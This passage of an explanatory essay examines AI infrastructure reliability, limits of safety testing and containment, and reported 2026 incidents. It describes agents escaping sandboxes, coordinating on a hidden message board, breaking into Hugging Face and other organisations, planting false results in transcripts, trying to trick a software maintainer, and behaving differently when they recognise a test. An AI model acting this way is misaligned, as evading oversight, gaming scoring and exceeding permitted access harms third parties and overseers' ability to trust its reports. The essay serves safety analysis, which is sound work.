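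A company might also rebuild its infrastructure to make it more secure. Shlegeris reports that employees of AI companies often propose rewriting everything because they fear that attackers already know of weaknesses in off-the-shelf software, or have planted some. The company might also move to a new data centre with better physical protection, which could rule out its existing cloud provider and so require a lot of new code.

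Replacing a popular program with an internal one could easily make security worse, because the new program hasn't had millions of people using it and reporting its faults. Readers of the post pointed out that it seems risky to have models write the new code if they might be scheming. One suggested using an older model that is too weak to be a catastrophic risk, but wondered whether it might already be sneaky enough to plant a weakness.

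Shlegeris reaches no firm conclusion. Talking to infrastructure engineers at AI companies helped him somewhat, but most had not thought through what would happen during rapid growth.

### How fast each layer changes

The layers beneath and around a model change at very different speeds, and some already change very often. One is serving software, which passes users' requests to a model and returns its answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), changes the company made to this software on 25, 26 and 29 August 2025 caused faults or made them worse. The company presumably made other changes that caused no trouble.

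| Layer | Typical time to build or replace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Several years | TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024 |
| Chip generations | One to two years | Nvidia introduced Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026 |
| Data centres | Months to years | xAI says it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days |
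| Kernels and drivers | Months | The Linux project releases a new kernel version every nine or ten weeks |
| Models | Months | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026 |
| Serving software | Days | Anthropic made at least three changes within five days in August 2025 |
| Prompts and tools | Minutes | An employee edits the assistant's instructions |

These are intervals between new versions, and users may take much longer to switch. A company that buys new chips every year usually keeps the old ones running, so it has to support several generations at once. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and has to check each change on all of them.

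Cheap AI labour would speed up some of these layers more than others. Agents can write a new driver in an afternoon, but a chip factory needs concrete, machinery and permits. The processors that defenders rely on would therefore change relatively slowly, while the software that runs on them could change much faster than it does now. Most of the firm's invariants depend on that software, which includes the kernel, the scheduler and the network settings.

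AI systems already write much of the code at some companies. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Both companies sell AI coding tools and reported their own figures, and they may measure AI-written code differently.

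Neither figure is enough to answer Shlegeris's question, because neither separates the code by layer. A line in a script that draws a graph counts as much as a line in the job scheduler. If Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code overall, its share of the security-critical part could be almost anything if that part is small. An outsider would need a separate figure for each layer to judge whether AI agents have moved from using the infrastructure to building it.

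### Processors that miscalculate

A layer that rarely changes can still be unreliable. Programmers usually assume that a processor either calculates correctly or stops with an error. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta, in which this assumption failed. Files were disappearing from a database because the program that decompressed them skipped any file whose size it calculated as zero, and one machine sometimes got zero for files that weren't empty.

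The machine's logs showed no fault. After a long search, the engineers found that one of its cores (the units in a processor that carry out instructions) got certain calculations wrong. The whole-number part of 1.1^53 is 156, but this core always gave 0. It correctly gave 142 for 1.1^52 and 1,692 for 1.1^78, so it would probably have passed a quick test.

Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with silent faults of this kind. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem at Google, which found a few bad cores per several thousand machines, and calls such cores "mercurial". The faults come from tiny manufacturing defects, and some appear only after months of use. The paper also reports that small changes to a program can make it much more or less reliable, because a fault may affect only one part of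 a core. A harmless software update can therefore expose a defect that had never mattered.

The chips used for AI seem to be worse. Meta (2025) reports about one silent fault per thousand devices, whereas the industry had reduced an older type of error, in which radiation flips a stored bit, to about one per million. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on up to 16,000 chips. At one fault per thousand devices, about 16 of those chips would be faulty, and the chance that all of them were sound would be around one in 9 million. At one per million, that chance would be 98%.

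Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite Meta's report that silent faults caused six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google's estimate that a silent fault affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. These figures are only a rough guide, partly because Meta's count leaves out faults that didn't interrupt training.

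Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent faults. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that makes two healthy machines produce exactly the same numbers, so any difference had to come from the fault. In a single training step, the error in the gradient (the set of adjustments to the model's parameters) was never more than about 5% of the gradient's true size. But over many steps, the parameters drifted away from those on the healthy machine, even though the loss stayed similar. Most models fine-tuned on the faulty machines turned out about as well as those fine-tuned on healthy ones, but on some machines the loss suddenly jumped, and in a few cases this ruined the model.

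Some of the 15 machines had passed their checks when new and failed only after use in training. Three made no errors in one of the experiments, although they had failed the provider's tests. A defender therefore can't reliably tell whether a machine is faulty by testing it once.

Many software checks look for impossible results, such as infinity or "not a number". *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in a modern data-centre chip, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Such a check would have caught only 1.01% of the 600 million corrupted values, because about half were zeros and the rest were ordinary but wrong numbers. However, one faulty chip can produce many corrupted values, and a single impossible one is enough for the fault to be noticed.

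Watching the loss can also miss the most harmful errors. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted different parts of the calculation while training two small language models. Most errors in the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, caused a large jump in the loss that faded as training continued. Errors in the part that determines which earlier words the model attends to hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Xia and colleagues protect that part by calculating it twice and comparing the results, and they monitor the other parts for unusual values. Their full set of protections slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76% on two models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

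Meta relies mainly on regular testing. One tool tests every machine in the fleet during maintenance, every 45 to 60 days. A fault that appeared just after a test could last through nearly all of a 54-day stretch of training before the next test. A second tool runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. A third looks for suspicious patterns in the errors that programs report, and Meta says it outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

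These studies concern accidents, but an accident can also break a security invariant. Meta notes that silent faults can bypass rules about privacy and integrity. The software firm's database runs a calculation to check whether a user may read a file, and a faulty core could get it wrong.

### Eighty answers to one question

Processors that work correctly can also give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how randomly chat software picks each token (a word or part of a word). At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time.

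Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which a large Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

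The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 leaves 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and that can change everything the model writes afterwards.

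The server processes many users' requests together in a batch. Given the same set of requests, it would add the numbers in the same order and produce the same answers. But to save time, the software adds the numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, though not on what they write.

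This makes failures harder to investigate. If the coding assistant deletes a test, its supplier may not be able to reproduce the deletion even with the same request and the same random numbers, because the server was busier at the time. Thinking Machines solved the problem with software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds instead of 26. A supplier can therefore get repeatable answers if it accepts slower software, but a company short of computing power would probably choose the faster version.

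### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August 2025, users of Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually traced the problem to three faults in the infrastructure that served the models. From 5 August, the first fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers made it far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

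A fault that affects a small share of requests can reach many people. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first.

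The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a word in Thai. The third was the hardest to find, and it had a longer history:

1. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes discarded the most probable token. Different parts of the calculation were rounding numbers differently and so disagreed about which token was the most probable. The engineers added a workaround.
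2. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the workaround.
3. The workaround had also been hiding another fault. The software used a quick, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for some batch sizes and model configurations the method returned completely wrong results.
4. The fault came and went for reasons that seemed irrelevant, such as which operations ran before it or whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

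The answers got worse after the engineers replaced a workaround with a proper repair. In Perrow's terms, this is an unfamiliar interaction between parts, and it happened in conventional software that people could read line by line.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and trial releases to small groups of users didn't reveal the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores hardly changed. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. The company began investigating in late August and finished fixing its own service in mid-September. It has since written more sensitive tests and planned to run them continuously on its live systems.

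Anthropic doesn't describe any of these faults as a security breach. But a test result applies to a model together with the servers that ran it, so changing the servers can make the result out of date. The software firm might test its assistant in July, decide which tasks to trust it with, and by September be using the same model on servers that behave differently.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification seems to offer a solution, because a proof covers every possible input, not only the tested ones. The proof of seL4, the best-known verified microkernel, covers about 8,700 lines of code. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel will never violate its specification, however capable the program running on it.

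A proof that a program is correct depends on the specification matching what its authors meant, the proof-checking tools working correctly, the unverified software around the program behaving as the proof requires, and the hardware behaving as described. Any of these assumptions can fail without a mistake in the proof. The Facebook program that skipped empty files was correct, and a proof could have shown that it never skips a non-empty file, but it would still have lost files on the faulty core.

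In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues tested how well such assumptions hold. They examined three systems in which several computers cooperate by exchanging messages. The developers of each system had proved important parts of it correct. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers cooperate. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where one side relied on something that the other didn't provide. The rest were in the specifications or the verification tools.

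These results are encouraging about proof, since the researchers found no errors in the part the proofs were meant to protect. Testers can also use the results to decide where to look. But the boundary between verified and unverified code is a weak point during rapid change, because someone who replaces the unverified code may not know what the proof assumes.

The best-known failure of a hardware assumption became public in January 2018, when researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two weaknesses that affected most processors then in use. To save time, a modern processor starts work on instructions that the program may not need, and discards the results if they aren't needed. Designers of operating systems had assumed that this discarded work could not reveal anything to a program, but it left traces from which a program could work out data belonging to the kernel or to another program.

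A correct proof about a kernel could still have failed to prevent this, because it would have described an idealised processor that leaves no such traces. Chip makers had already used the technique for more than 20 years, so even a very stable layer can contain a false assumption that nobody has noticed. The processors had also gained speed by weakening the separation between programs, which is the kind of trade-off that worries Shlegeris. Suppliers soon released software changes that reduced the danger, but these slowed some programs, and some repairs needed new chips.

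The other difficulty with proof is the labour it takes. Verifying 8,700 lines took about 20 person-years, or roughly 435 lines per engineer per year, and engineers have to redo part of the proof whenever the code changes. Nobody could keep that up for software that changes every few days. Cheap AI labour might help, however, because a proof-checking program checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. One reader of Shlegeris's post suggested that companies should accept infrastructure code from an untrusted model only if it comes with a proof that the code meets a specification written by a person or a trusted model, but wasn't sure this would be enough. An untrusted model could then write both the code and the proof, but people would still have to check the specification, the boundaries with unverified code and the behaviour of the chips.

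## Do tests and security boundaries hold when the system becomes more capable?

Nobody can yet prove what a trained model will do, so the software firm tests each new coding assistant on a copy of its systems before giving it access to the real ones. The results describe one model under test conditions, but the firm will rely on them after the assistant has real access, when the supplier may have replaced the model with a more capable one.

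The philosopher John Danaher called one argument against fears of an AI catastrophe the "safety test objection". The argument is that engineers will find out whether an AI system is safe if they rigorously test it in a constrained environment before they release it.

### Two barrels

If someone draws 300 apples at random from a barrel and finds none rotten, she can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the apples in it are rotten, but she has no statistical guarantee about a second barrel. If both barrels came from the same orchard on the same day, the first is still good evidence about the second, though that inference depends on what she knows about the orchard.

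An AI system can behave well during testing and badly after it has become more capable or gained real access, even if the way it makes decisions never changes. Some AI safety researchers call this a "context disaster".

Suppose the coding assistant always takes the action most likely to pass the firm's tests. A weak version's best option is to repair the code, which works 80% of the time. A more capable version finds a way to alter the test server, which works 99% of the time. Both versions follow the same rule, and the firm approved of everything the weak one did. The firm could forbid altering the server, but if the assistant is cognitively uncontainable, nobody can list the other actions it might find.

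A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well to pass it. Yudkowsky imagines a deal in which a stranger is supposed to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, but could steal ten billion from you instead if he is a con man. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday won't show whether he is honest, because a con man would hand them over too.

Bayes' rule makes the point exact. When a system passes a test, the odds that it is safe are multiplied by

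P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe).

If a safe system always passes a test and an unsafe one passes half the time, ten independent passes multiply the odds that a system is safe by 2^10, or 1,024. If the unsafe system always passes too, no number of passes changes those odds.

The argument shows only that good results in the first barrel don't guarantee good behaviour in the second, not that good behaviour will disappear. It also concerns outward behaviour, and developers might get better evidence from inside the system, for instance by recording its reasoning before it has learned to hide anything. People who expect AI systems to be hard to align with human intentions think a context disaster should rate about 1 out of 10 for surprise. That is a judgement about how such systems are likely to work, and the barrel argument alone doesn't support it.

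### Small steps between models

One reply is that successive models differ only a little. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes a "soft takeoff", in which abilities grow gradually and people can learn about them by experiment.

Gradual change gives some warning. Suppose the rate of some failure rises tenfold with each new model, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 over three new models. Testing the second-to-last model, which fails 1 time in 1,000, has a 63% chance of showing the failure within 1,000 runs. If the rate instead jumps from zero to 1 in 100 in one step, tests of earlier models could not have shown it.

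Such a jump could happen in a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system that is good at AI research improves itself very rapidly. Babcock and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's point that even without a hard takeoff, gradual growth may make new plans possible once a system passes human ability. For example, a modest gain in accuracy per step makes the 30-step attack described earlier practical.

The reply also assumes that developers repeat their tests and recheck the test environment at every step. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 89 days, an environment last checked six months earlier will have to contain a model that can complete tasks about four times as long.

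### What a test environment has to guarantee

Testing a capable system can itself be dangerous. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, imagine an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a clever person, that learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. It finds bugs in the game that let it set the score directly. Still pursuing only a high score, it then finds bugs in the software that runs the game, and ends up running its own code on a server that may be connected to the internet.

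They therefore propose a container, software that stops an AGI from breaking the invariants its developers rely on. It should guarantee that:

- the AGI has no input or output channels except the intended ones, and cannot store information that lasts from one test to the next;
- the AGI cannot alter its logs or what a programmer sees when inspecting it;
- the checks that shut the AGI down if it misbehaves work reliably, and it can neither remove them nor examine them in detail;
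- running the AGI again on the same inputs, with the same random numbers, gives the same result;
- developers can restore the hardware to a clean state after each test;
- experiments that run at the same time, or on the same hardware, cannot communicate with each other.

Disconnecting the computer from the internet meets only part of the first requirement and does not protect the logs. Some of the other requirements are hard to meet even without a hostile AI. For example, the server that returned 80 answers to one question would fail the fourth, and jobs that can infer each other's activity from a shared processor would fail the last.

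No software available in 2016 met all six requirements. Babcock and colleagues hoped to come close to meeting them by layering several imperfect barriers, with alarms that would let developers stop an AGI before it got through the next layer. They also wanted the container to hold an AGI that was much more intelligent than expected.

In *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018) criticise "stovepiped" containment designs, whose mechanisms are not integrated with each other. Such designs in effect treat an AGI as fixed, but they argue that it changes as it gains experience, and that separate controls leave gaps that become more dangerous in a changing environment.

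The criticism is only partly fair. Overlapping layers were meant to deal with gaps between controls, and Pittman and colleagues offer no experiment showing that the layers would fail. But a list of invariants doesn't specify when a developer should check them again, and this caused problems for several organisations in 2026.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI assumed that AI agents in its internal cybersecurity tests could not reach the internet or communicate with each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it had tested and validated the sandbox, the isolated environment each agent worked in. In July 2026, agents got past these controls, shared information on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

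OpenAI investigated the attack with outside advisers. It also asked two people from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate separately, which they did over six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators took no payment, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check its account of the weeks before.

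The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. OpenAI isolated the research model and delayed some of its training, which the company says came at significant cost.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs of trouble. One team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. Engineers rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

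OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

The test probably made matters worse because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Many already had an answer obtained by cheating, but kept attacking because they wrongly expected the scoring software to reject it.

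One invariant, the integrity of the records, partly held. The agents tried to hide their cheating, and Greenblatt reports that they planted false results in more than 7% of the transcripts. The planted results that the investigators saw were all easy to notice, and they found no case of an agent altering the original records behind the transcripts. If an agent had altered those records, the investigators might have known much less about the incident.

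The message board also undermines the statistics of the first barrel. More draws give proportionally more information only if they are independent, and 1,200 agents that share discoveries are closer to one large system than to 1,200 independent draws. A developer who had tested a single agent 1,200 times without letting it leave messages would have learned little about what the group could do.

### Anthropic's three incidents

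*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic ran the tests with Irregular, a company that builds such tests for AI developers. The models were looking for secret information supposedly hidden in a fictional company. Anthropic assumed that the models had no internet access and told them so, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

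Anthropic discovered this by reviewing 141,006 old test runs after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had noticed nothing. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR.

In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of these incidents.

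Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of missing all six. Testing the network connection before the runs began could have revealed the problem without anyone having to read them.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and assumed that they would not use it against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs of a security exercise in July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code.

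AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. The institute published its findings in August and planned an independent review by METR. AISI has found no resulting harm, and the maintainer refused the code. But the institute had to stop related tests, withdraw its staff's access to the most capable models and warn the people affected. It acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

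Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five, included at least one such action. This rate is not a reliable estimate for other settings, because the runs were not independent (some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind) and AISI had switched off the models' usual filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means.

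### Google's Gemini

Google and Irregular assumed that Gemini had no internet access during tests in May, but it did. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that Gemini entered the systems of three real companies that had the same names as fictional ones in the test. Google says the model stopped each time it recognised that a company was real.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the incidents, and Google confirmed them in September. The public account therefore rests largely on statements from Google and Irregular, which both had a stake in how the incidents were portrayed. Google told the three companies what had happened and reports no further damage after the model stopped. It had not told the public because it considered its safety measures to have worked, although they stopped the model only after it was already inside.

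ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Claude, unlike Gemini, did not stop, but Anthropic says that one of its three models did stop.

### Cases that surfaced later

These four cases are probably a small part of the total. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a test that Irregular had misconfigured.

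On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency announced that models under test had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), the organisations learned of the intrusions only because the AI companies came forward. The agency did not name the organisations or the companies, so some of these cases may already be known.

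Discovery has been slow as well. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian news report that draws on Fortune, reports 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page. OpenAI had just added four from June, three of which it discovered only in August or September. A low incident count at any given time is therefore weak evidence that boundaries are holding.

### An open connection or a new ability?

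The four main cases support different conclusions because their assumptions failed for different reasons:

| Case | Why the assumption failed | Closest warning from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents got past working controls | Tampering with tests; channels between tests |
| Anthropic | Someone had left a connection open | Accidental connections |
| AISI | Agents misused access that AISI had allowed | Manipulation of people |
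| Gemini | Someone had left a connection open | Accidental connections |

When someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the incident shows that nobody checked it properly, but not whether a working barrier would have stopped the model. Anthropic similarly argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. Anthropic stands to benefit from this conclusion, but its report that the models used only basic techniques supports it.

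The harm from such a mistake still depends on how capable the model is. A model that could only write text would have done nothing with an open connection, whereas the models of 2026 could use one to break into companies. Staff who had made the same mistake for years without consequences might reasonably, but wrongly, have thought it harmless.

AISI chose to leave its connection open. It says it had accepted this risk with earlier models but did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable. This is the clearest example of agents doing something new with a permission that had not changed.

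Only the OpenAI case is good evidence that current models can defeat a barrier that engineers have built and tested. The agents combined several previously unknown weaknesses. But ordinary failures also contributed a great deal. Monitors were not running, and warnings did not reach the right people, so the case isn't evidence that the agents would have succeeded against a well-monitored sandbox.

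Babcock and colleagues foresaw much of this in 2016. They predicted that an AGI that knew it was being tested would probably want to pass the test, take control of its test environment, influence the outside world and look for security weaknesses. The most common reason agents gave for joining the Hugging Face attack was to learn how to trick the scoring software. Babcock and colleagues also warned that developers might create unintended connections while working around technical problems, and that an AGI might manipulate people.

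The timing was harder to foresee. Babcock and colleagues thought a sufficiently intelligent AGI could be many decades away, but agents were doing most of these things ten years later. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and fears it might be the last.

### When a model recognises a test, or imagines one

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to tell when someone is evaluating them (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). He worries that testers must then guess how a model would behave when nobody is watching.

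The effect on test results can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of real cases, but recognises a share d of tests and always behaves well in those. The tester will measure a failure rate of

r × (1 − d).

If r is 2% and d is 90%, the measured rate is 0.2%. Three hundred tests would then have a 55% chance of finding nothing. If the model never recognised a test, that chance would be 0.2%.

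Test recognition also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a model and its successor both misbehave in 2% of real uses, but never in tests they recognise. If the first recognises 50% of tests and the second 90%, the measured failure rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, a fivefold improvement that doesn't exist in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise without correcting this error. To correct it, the tester needs an estimate of d, the share of tests a model recognises, but a model doesn't always write down that it has recognised a test.

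In one of the 2026 cases, Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and took the real internet for a simulation. It at first reasoned correctly that its actions would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but then concluded that it wasn't, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. None of the AGI goals listed in 2016 covers a system that reaches the outside world and mistakes it for part of the test.

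Recognising that a target was real did not always make a model stop. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but carried on each time. In two of the runs, it did so because it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. A newer research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. This might mean that newer models behave better, but Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

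Tests can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in use. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT. That is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but the software firm's coding assistant has different instructions and tools, so neither rate applies to it.

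### Harder tests and less time

Better models also need harder security tests, because a test can't show which model is more dangerous once every leading model gets nearly full marks. Anthropic's first security tests, in February 2025, used 40 challenges. By the time it released Mythos 5, it was also testing whether models could find previously unknown weaknesses. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had together solved 700 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to it.

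Replacing a test is expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark, built from serious, unpublished weaknesses. Each weakness can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 40 would cost $2 million to $4 million. Canal would also have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a single connection that limits how many requests they can send. A tester who makes 100 attempts a day and finds no failures in three weeks can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.14%. After three days without a failure, she can be equally confident only that it is below about 1%. Chan says access is limited because companies grant it voluntarily and testers have to stay on good terms with them.

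Giving outside testers longer access just before release would still be too late for some dangers. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims would already cause harm during training or internal tests. Some testers therefore want outsiders to examine models while companies are still training them. OpenAI's message board first appeared during a training run in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

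## How to design defences for behaviour that cannot be fully forecast

If the software firm expects its coding assistant to delete failing tests, it can block deletions. But it can't list everything that might go wrong, so it can also copy the billing database every hour and restore it after damage of any kind. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called preventing predicted dangers "anticipation" and coping with unpredicted ones "resilience". A magazine article reposted by the blogger marhar (2007) quotes his examples from medicine. Banning the sale of certain drugs is anticipation, while an industry that can invent drugs for new diseases gives society resilience.

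### When to prevent and when to recover

Anticipation works when people can identify a danger and preventing it costs less than the harm it would probably do. Money spent on a danger that never arrives is wasted, and it doesn't help with dangers that the planners missed. Resilience works when somebody notices the damage in time and can repair it. A firm that copies its database every hour loses at most an hour's work, whether a bug, a burglar or a fire destroyed the database. But if an attacker has read the customers' bank details, restoring the database doesn't make them secret again.

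In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky argues that resilience is usually a better strategy than prevention, though he accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Lodge (2009) connects this choice to Perrow's normal accidents. If some accidents are inevitable, an organisation has to decide how much to spend on preventing them and how much on dealing with the aftermath, much as a town by a river has to choose between higher flood walls and more rescue boats. The International Risk Governance Council's guide to resilience (IRGC, 2018) adds that risk assessment mostly prepares a system for threats of a specific kind or intensity. For example, a wall built for a two-metre flood may be little use against a three-metre one.

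Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, which would give people time to notice harms and adapt. They also doubt that developers can build all the necessary safety into the model, since whether an output is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would put more of the defence elsewhere, such as in email filters. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because society would then depend on those companies never failing.

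The main objection to relying on resilience is that some failures are impossible to recover from. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the risks that the company prepares for in advance, one of which is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) consider AI agents that could rapidly improve until they were able to cause tens of millions of deaths. They don't reject resilience, but they want developers to be cautious until somebody has shown that society could withstand attacks on that scale.

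Resilience also takes time to build. Clymer and colleagues call it "adaptation lag" when safety measures fall behind fast-changing capabilities, and write that most safety practices need over two years of preparation. An ability that doubled every four months would grow 64-fold in two years.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for both sides. Slow adoption gave no protection, because the attack came mostly from an unreleased research model. But the damage was limited, and Hugging Face kept operating. I think the firm should match its strategy to the harm, putting most of its preventive effort into the few actions it couldn't undo, such as revealing bank details, and relying more on recovery for the rest.

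### Three ways to connect an assistant to a database

The three views of predictability suggest different designs. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can foresee what a sufficiently capable system will do, the firm should keep such an assistant away from the billing database, and developers should not build systems they can't control. Keeping the assistant out protects against failures nobody has imagined, but the firm loses the work the assistant could have done there.

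Zhou and colleagues would let the assistant work wherever an assessor can predict success, and leave the date calculations to the programmers. The firm would keep most of the benefit, but new kinds of task or attackers could still make the assessor's predictions wrong.

Perrow's work suggests focusing on what happens after a mistake. The assistant could work on a copy of the database, while a simple program applies its changes to 100 real invoices, waits an hour, and then applies them to the rest. If a renamed column causes the scheduler to write zeros, the firm loses 100 invoices instead of 4,000. This doesn't require predicting the mistake, but someone has to notice the zeros within the hour, and every change takes longer.

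The firm can combine these designs by withholding the bank details, using an assessor to choose tasks, and applying changes slowly. Developers also combine defences. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring while training a model, because it is then less certain how the model will behave. As the model gains broader access, the company relies more on the model's alignment (its tendency to do what people intend) and on controls in the surrounding system.

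### What each precaution assumes

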